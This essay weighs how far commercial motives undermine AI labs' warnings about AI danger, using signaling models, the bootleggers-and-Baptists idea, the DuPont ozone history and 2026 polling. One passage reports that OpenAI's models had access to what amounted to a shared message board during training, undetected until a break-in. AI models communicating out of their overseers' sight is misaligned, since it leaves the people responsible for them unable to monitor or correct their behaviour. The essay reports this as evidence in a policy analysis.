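In the best-known example from Crawford and Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission", the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number measures how dangerous AI is. A government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while a lab wants them 0.1 stricter because stricter rules would also hold back its competitors. If the government believed exact figures, the lab would report a number 0.1 too high, so the government can't take them at face value.

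The lab can still credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The government would then set rules at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A lab that saw a danger of 0.2 would want rules of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it would gain nothing by lying. But if the lab wanted rules 0.25 or more above the danger it saw, the government could learn nothing from its statements.

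A modest business motive therefore makes a warning vaguer but not worthless. On this model, an executive's broad claim that the danger is serious deserves more weight than a precise figure such as Amodei's 25%.

### Costly signals

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can be more convincing than a statement. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. But if able people find it easier than others to get a degree, the degree can reveal their ability even if the course taught them nothing useful.

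Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 10 to any lab, and the burden of letting outsiders inspect everything is 4 for a lab that follows its own safety rules and 15 for one that breaks them and would be found out. Only the careful lab gains by agreeing, so outsiders can infer from its agreement that it follows its rules. If the burden were 4 for both labs, both would agree and outsiders would learn nothing. Even a large sacrifice is therefore evidence of sincerity only if it is harder to bear, or less rewarding, for a lab that doesn't mean what it says.

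Several commitments by labs would pass this test:

- **Slowing down without waiting for rivals.** Any lab would lose sales, but a lab that fears an accident gets something it values in return. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is a modest example.
- **Letting evaluators publish without the company's consent.** This costs most for a lab that is hiding something.
- **Accepting legal liability for accidents.** A careful lab expects to pay less often than a careless one.
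- **Putting money at risk.** A lab could deposit a few billion dollars with an outside body and lose it if it broke a promise to slow down.

A company gives up little by signing an open letter, offering to slow down if everyone else does, or supporting a law that requires only what it already does. These actions are therefore weak evidence that it wants a slowdown.

The profit motive usually discourages a lab from slowing down alone. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and Martin thinks the stock market gives even sincere executives a strong incentive to keep going. Because of that pressure, a lab's decision to slow down alone is better evidence of sincerity.

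### Why outside checks make motive matter less

Inspection can make a lab's warning more credible without changing the lab's motive. Suppose a lab would give a false warning with probability *b* = 0.8. If the risk of exposure deters seven of every eight false warnings, *b* falls to 0.1, and the probability of danger given a warning rises from 24% to 71%.

Outsiders have already checked some of the evidence. Martin cites an account by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, of the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, bases much of his concern on the incident rather than on anything the executives wrote. He reports that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that the company discovered this only after the break-in. It is hard to see how OpenAI would profit from inventing such an embarrassing failure.

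The political communication scholar Dave Karpf doubts that evaluators inside the labs can stay independent. He points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from people deeply invested in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed.

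METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in November counts against the bleakest version of this prediction. But Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every lab, which would answer much of the objection if the law also settled who pays the evaluators.

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Musk suggested using self-interest to keep checks on new models honest, by giving competitors, who have a reason to find faults, a week or two to examine each one. Competitors would also have a reason to exaggerate the faults to delay a rival's release, so someone neutral would still need to judge their findings.

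### Bootleggers and Baptists

People who stand to profit from a rule often support it alongside people who have no financial stake in it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to support those politicians.

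We can use the bootleggers' profits to help predict what the law will look like, but not to judge whether Sunday drinking is harmful. Bootleggers want a ban on legal sales but not an effective ban on drinking, which would ruin them too.

Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler found a similar alliance in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmentalists wanted less sulphur pollution from American power stations, and producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep their customers. Congress adopted an approach that led new plants to install expensive cleaning equipment, even if they burned cleaner coal. The pollution was real, but a different rule could have reduced it more cheaply.

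The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called people who sincerely fear AI the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation the bootleggers, and warned that the bootleggers tend to win. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong. It also doesn't fit the labs perfectly, because an executive such as Amodei could be both.

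### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is a good example of a company that supported limits on its own product. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence of harm became strong enough, but opposed most restrictions for the next decade.

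In 1986, a year after British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica, DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which planned to halve CFC consumption in industrial countries by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont was still telling US senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. About three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop production.

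Historians disagree about how much profit influenced DuPont's support for restricting CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company had a commercial motive. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, while substitutes would sell at higher prices and few companies could develop them. Customers had little reason to buy the substitutes as long as CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed regulation to create a market. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans suspected American companies of having secretly developed substitutes.

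But DuPont had cut back its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, which a company planning to profit from them would be unlikely to do. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it had to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits. Its major changes of position came soon after new scientific findings. The commercial motive may have made it easier for DuPont to accept the evidence without being the main reason it did.

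The treaty worked regardless of the company's motive. Governments strengthened it until it required a complete phase-out of CFCs, and every country ratified it. A United Nations scientific assessment published in 2023 reported that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty bans. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

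Commercial interests may still have influenced which replacements came into use. Chemical companies sold hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate, and governments did not agree to phase those down until 2016. If officials had rejected the treaty because DuPont might profit, they would have lost the ozone layer's protection. If they had examined the replacements more closely, they might have prevented some of the warming.

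The comparison between DuPont and AI companies is limited because scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's help, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the labs. Governments therefore have to rely more on AI companies' testimony, so the companies' motives matter more than DuPont's did.

### How people treated the proposals in 2026

Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's warning seriously without letting him set the pace. He believes Amodei is sincere, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf trusts Altman and Musk less. He would rather have public bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for harm than let the industry design its own supervision.

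This connects the motive to the design of the rules and who enforces them, where it is most relevant. But Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A long wait before using new models in research would probably hurt Anthropic more than most competitors, and the company had opposed using federal rules as a shield against state lawsuits. Karpf wrote before Amodei proposed the wait but after Anthropic took its position on lawsuits.

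Others rejected the proposals because of who was making them. In its headline for *Anthropic Armageddon*, the Washington Examiner wrote that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Chinese critics described the calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Either accusation could be a good reason to check the proposals for terms that burden smaller companies or Chinese ones, but it doesn't bear on whether a swarm of AI agents could get out of control.

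Some supporters of pacing didn't need to trust the labs. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project wanted a slowdown and criticised OpenAI's version as too weak. Huamani reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but insisted that a handful of entities must not control it. That condition would suit Microsoft, which might otherwise be left outside the handful, but it is still sensible. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, had similarly advised policymakers to consider Amodei's views in an earlier essay with "healthy skepticism".

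### The interests of the people against a slowdown

The same test applies to people who say that AI is safe. Suppose a company always says AI is safe when there is no danger, and says so with probability *r* when there is. If the chance of danger starts at 20% and *r* is 0.1, the company's statement lowers that chance to about 2%. If the company would say AI is safe whether or not it was true, the chance stays at 20%.

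Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has as clear a business interest as anyone. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0% and accused the people warning about it of hidden motives, though he said he didn't know what those motives were. *AI labs ask to be slowed* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he had also suggested the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks doubled as a sales pitch.

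Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts Huang's 0% claim with his advice a few weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a lab could lose control of a model without the world ending. Still, Huang would lose sales in a slowdown, and he offered no way to check his 0% figure.

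His argument about the law is more useful because people can check it without knowing what Nvidia earns. He told CBS that the labs were really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He is partly right, since the labs did ask for an exemption from competition law. But he is wrong that they wanted no new laws, since Anthropic and OpenAI both called for mandatory federal rules.

Mark Zuckerberg said each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies faced "significant liability" if they caused harm. Meta was behind the leaders and could catch up if they slowed down while it did not. His claim about incentives is still worth checking against the record. Liability did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, a serious failure at OpenAI. Investors who own shares in a leading lab might profit from a joint slowdown, while those who fund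 new competitors could lose from rules that protect the leaders. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and helped fund the campaign against state AI laws, so his account of bootleggers also applies to his own side.

### How officials used the charge

Donald Trump's accusation against the labs' leaders was almost the opposite of most skeptics'. Shalev (2026), in *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*, quotes a post in which Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A statement against the speaker's own interest is usually more believable, but Trump treated the leaders' call for regulation as a sign that something was wrong and called the danger a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy".

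Sacks, his adviser, had argued that regulation would protect the labs from competitors. Both men could be right about different rules, but a single rule is unlikely to both bankrupt and entrench the leading labs. An official who makes the accusation should therefore say which rule would have which effect.

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks also blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the elections and to the threat from open-source AI. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* reports that when Trump phoned during Huang's interview at the podcasters' conference, Huang told him that he, Trump, "saw through all of that".

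Officials have interests of their own. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could make up as much as 2.5% of the US economy in 2027. A slowdown could hurt growth while Trump is in office, and Basu thinks the president sees the AI boom as his own. These interests are a reason to check Trump's reassurance as carefully as Amodei's warning.

### What the public believes

Most Americans distrust AI companies but still worry about AI. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 5% of adults said that people who represent their interests were leading AI development, while 47% said that such people were not, up from 37% a year earlier. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most voters doubt that AI executives will make choices that are good for society. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly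 had fallen after two years of improving attitudes.

In a poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These polls don't measure how dangerous AI is, but they suggest that distrust of executives hasn't made people reject a slowdown and may even be one reason they support it.

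Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies what Americans want from companies, found that 40% of the public thought losing the country's technological or military dominance would be a major problem if AI development paused.

Americans are less sure who should be in charge of AI. In a survey described in Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, only 18% of people chose an industry coalition to provide oversight. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), technology companies ranked fourth among those who should make decisions about advanced AI. That survey calls for some caution because its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for a pause, but its finding agrees with the others.

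The government has a similar problem. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with a global average of 54%. This was the lowest figure for any country in the report. If the government appointed the labs' evaluators and the industry paid them, many Americans would have reasons to distrust both the appointments and the funding.
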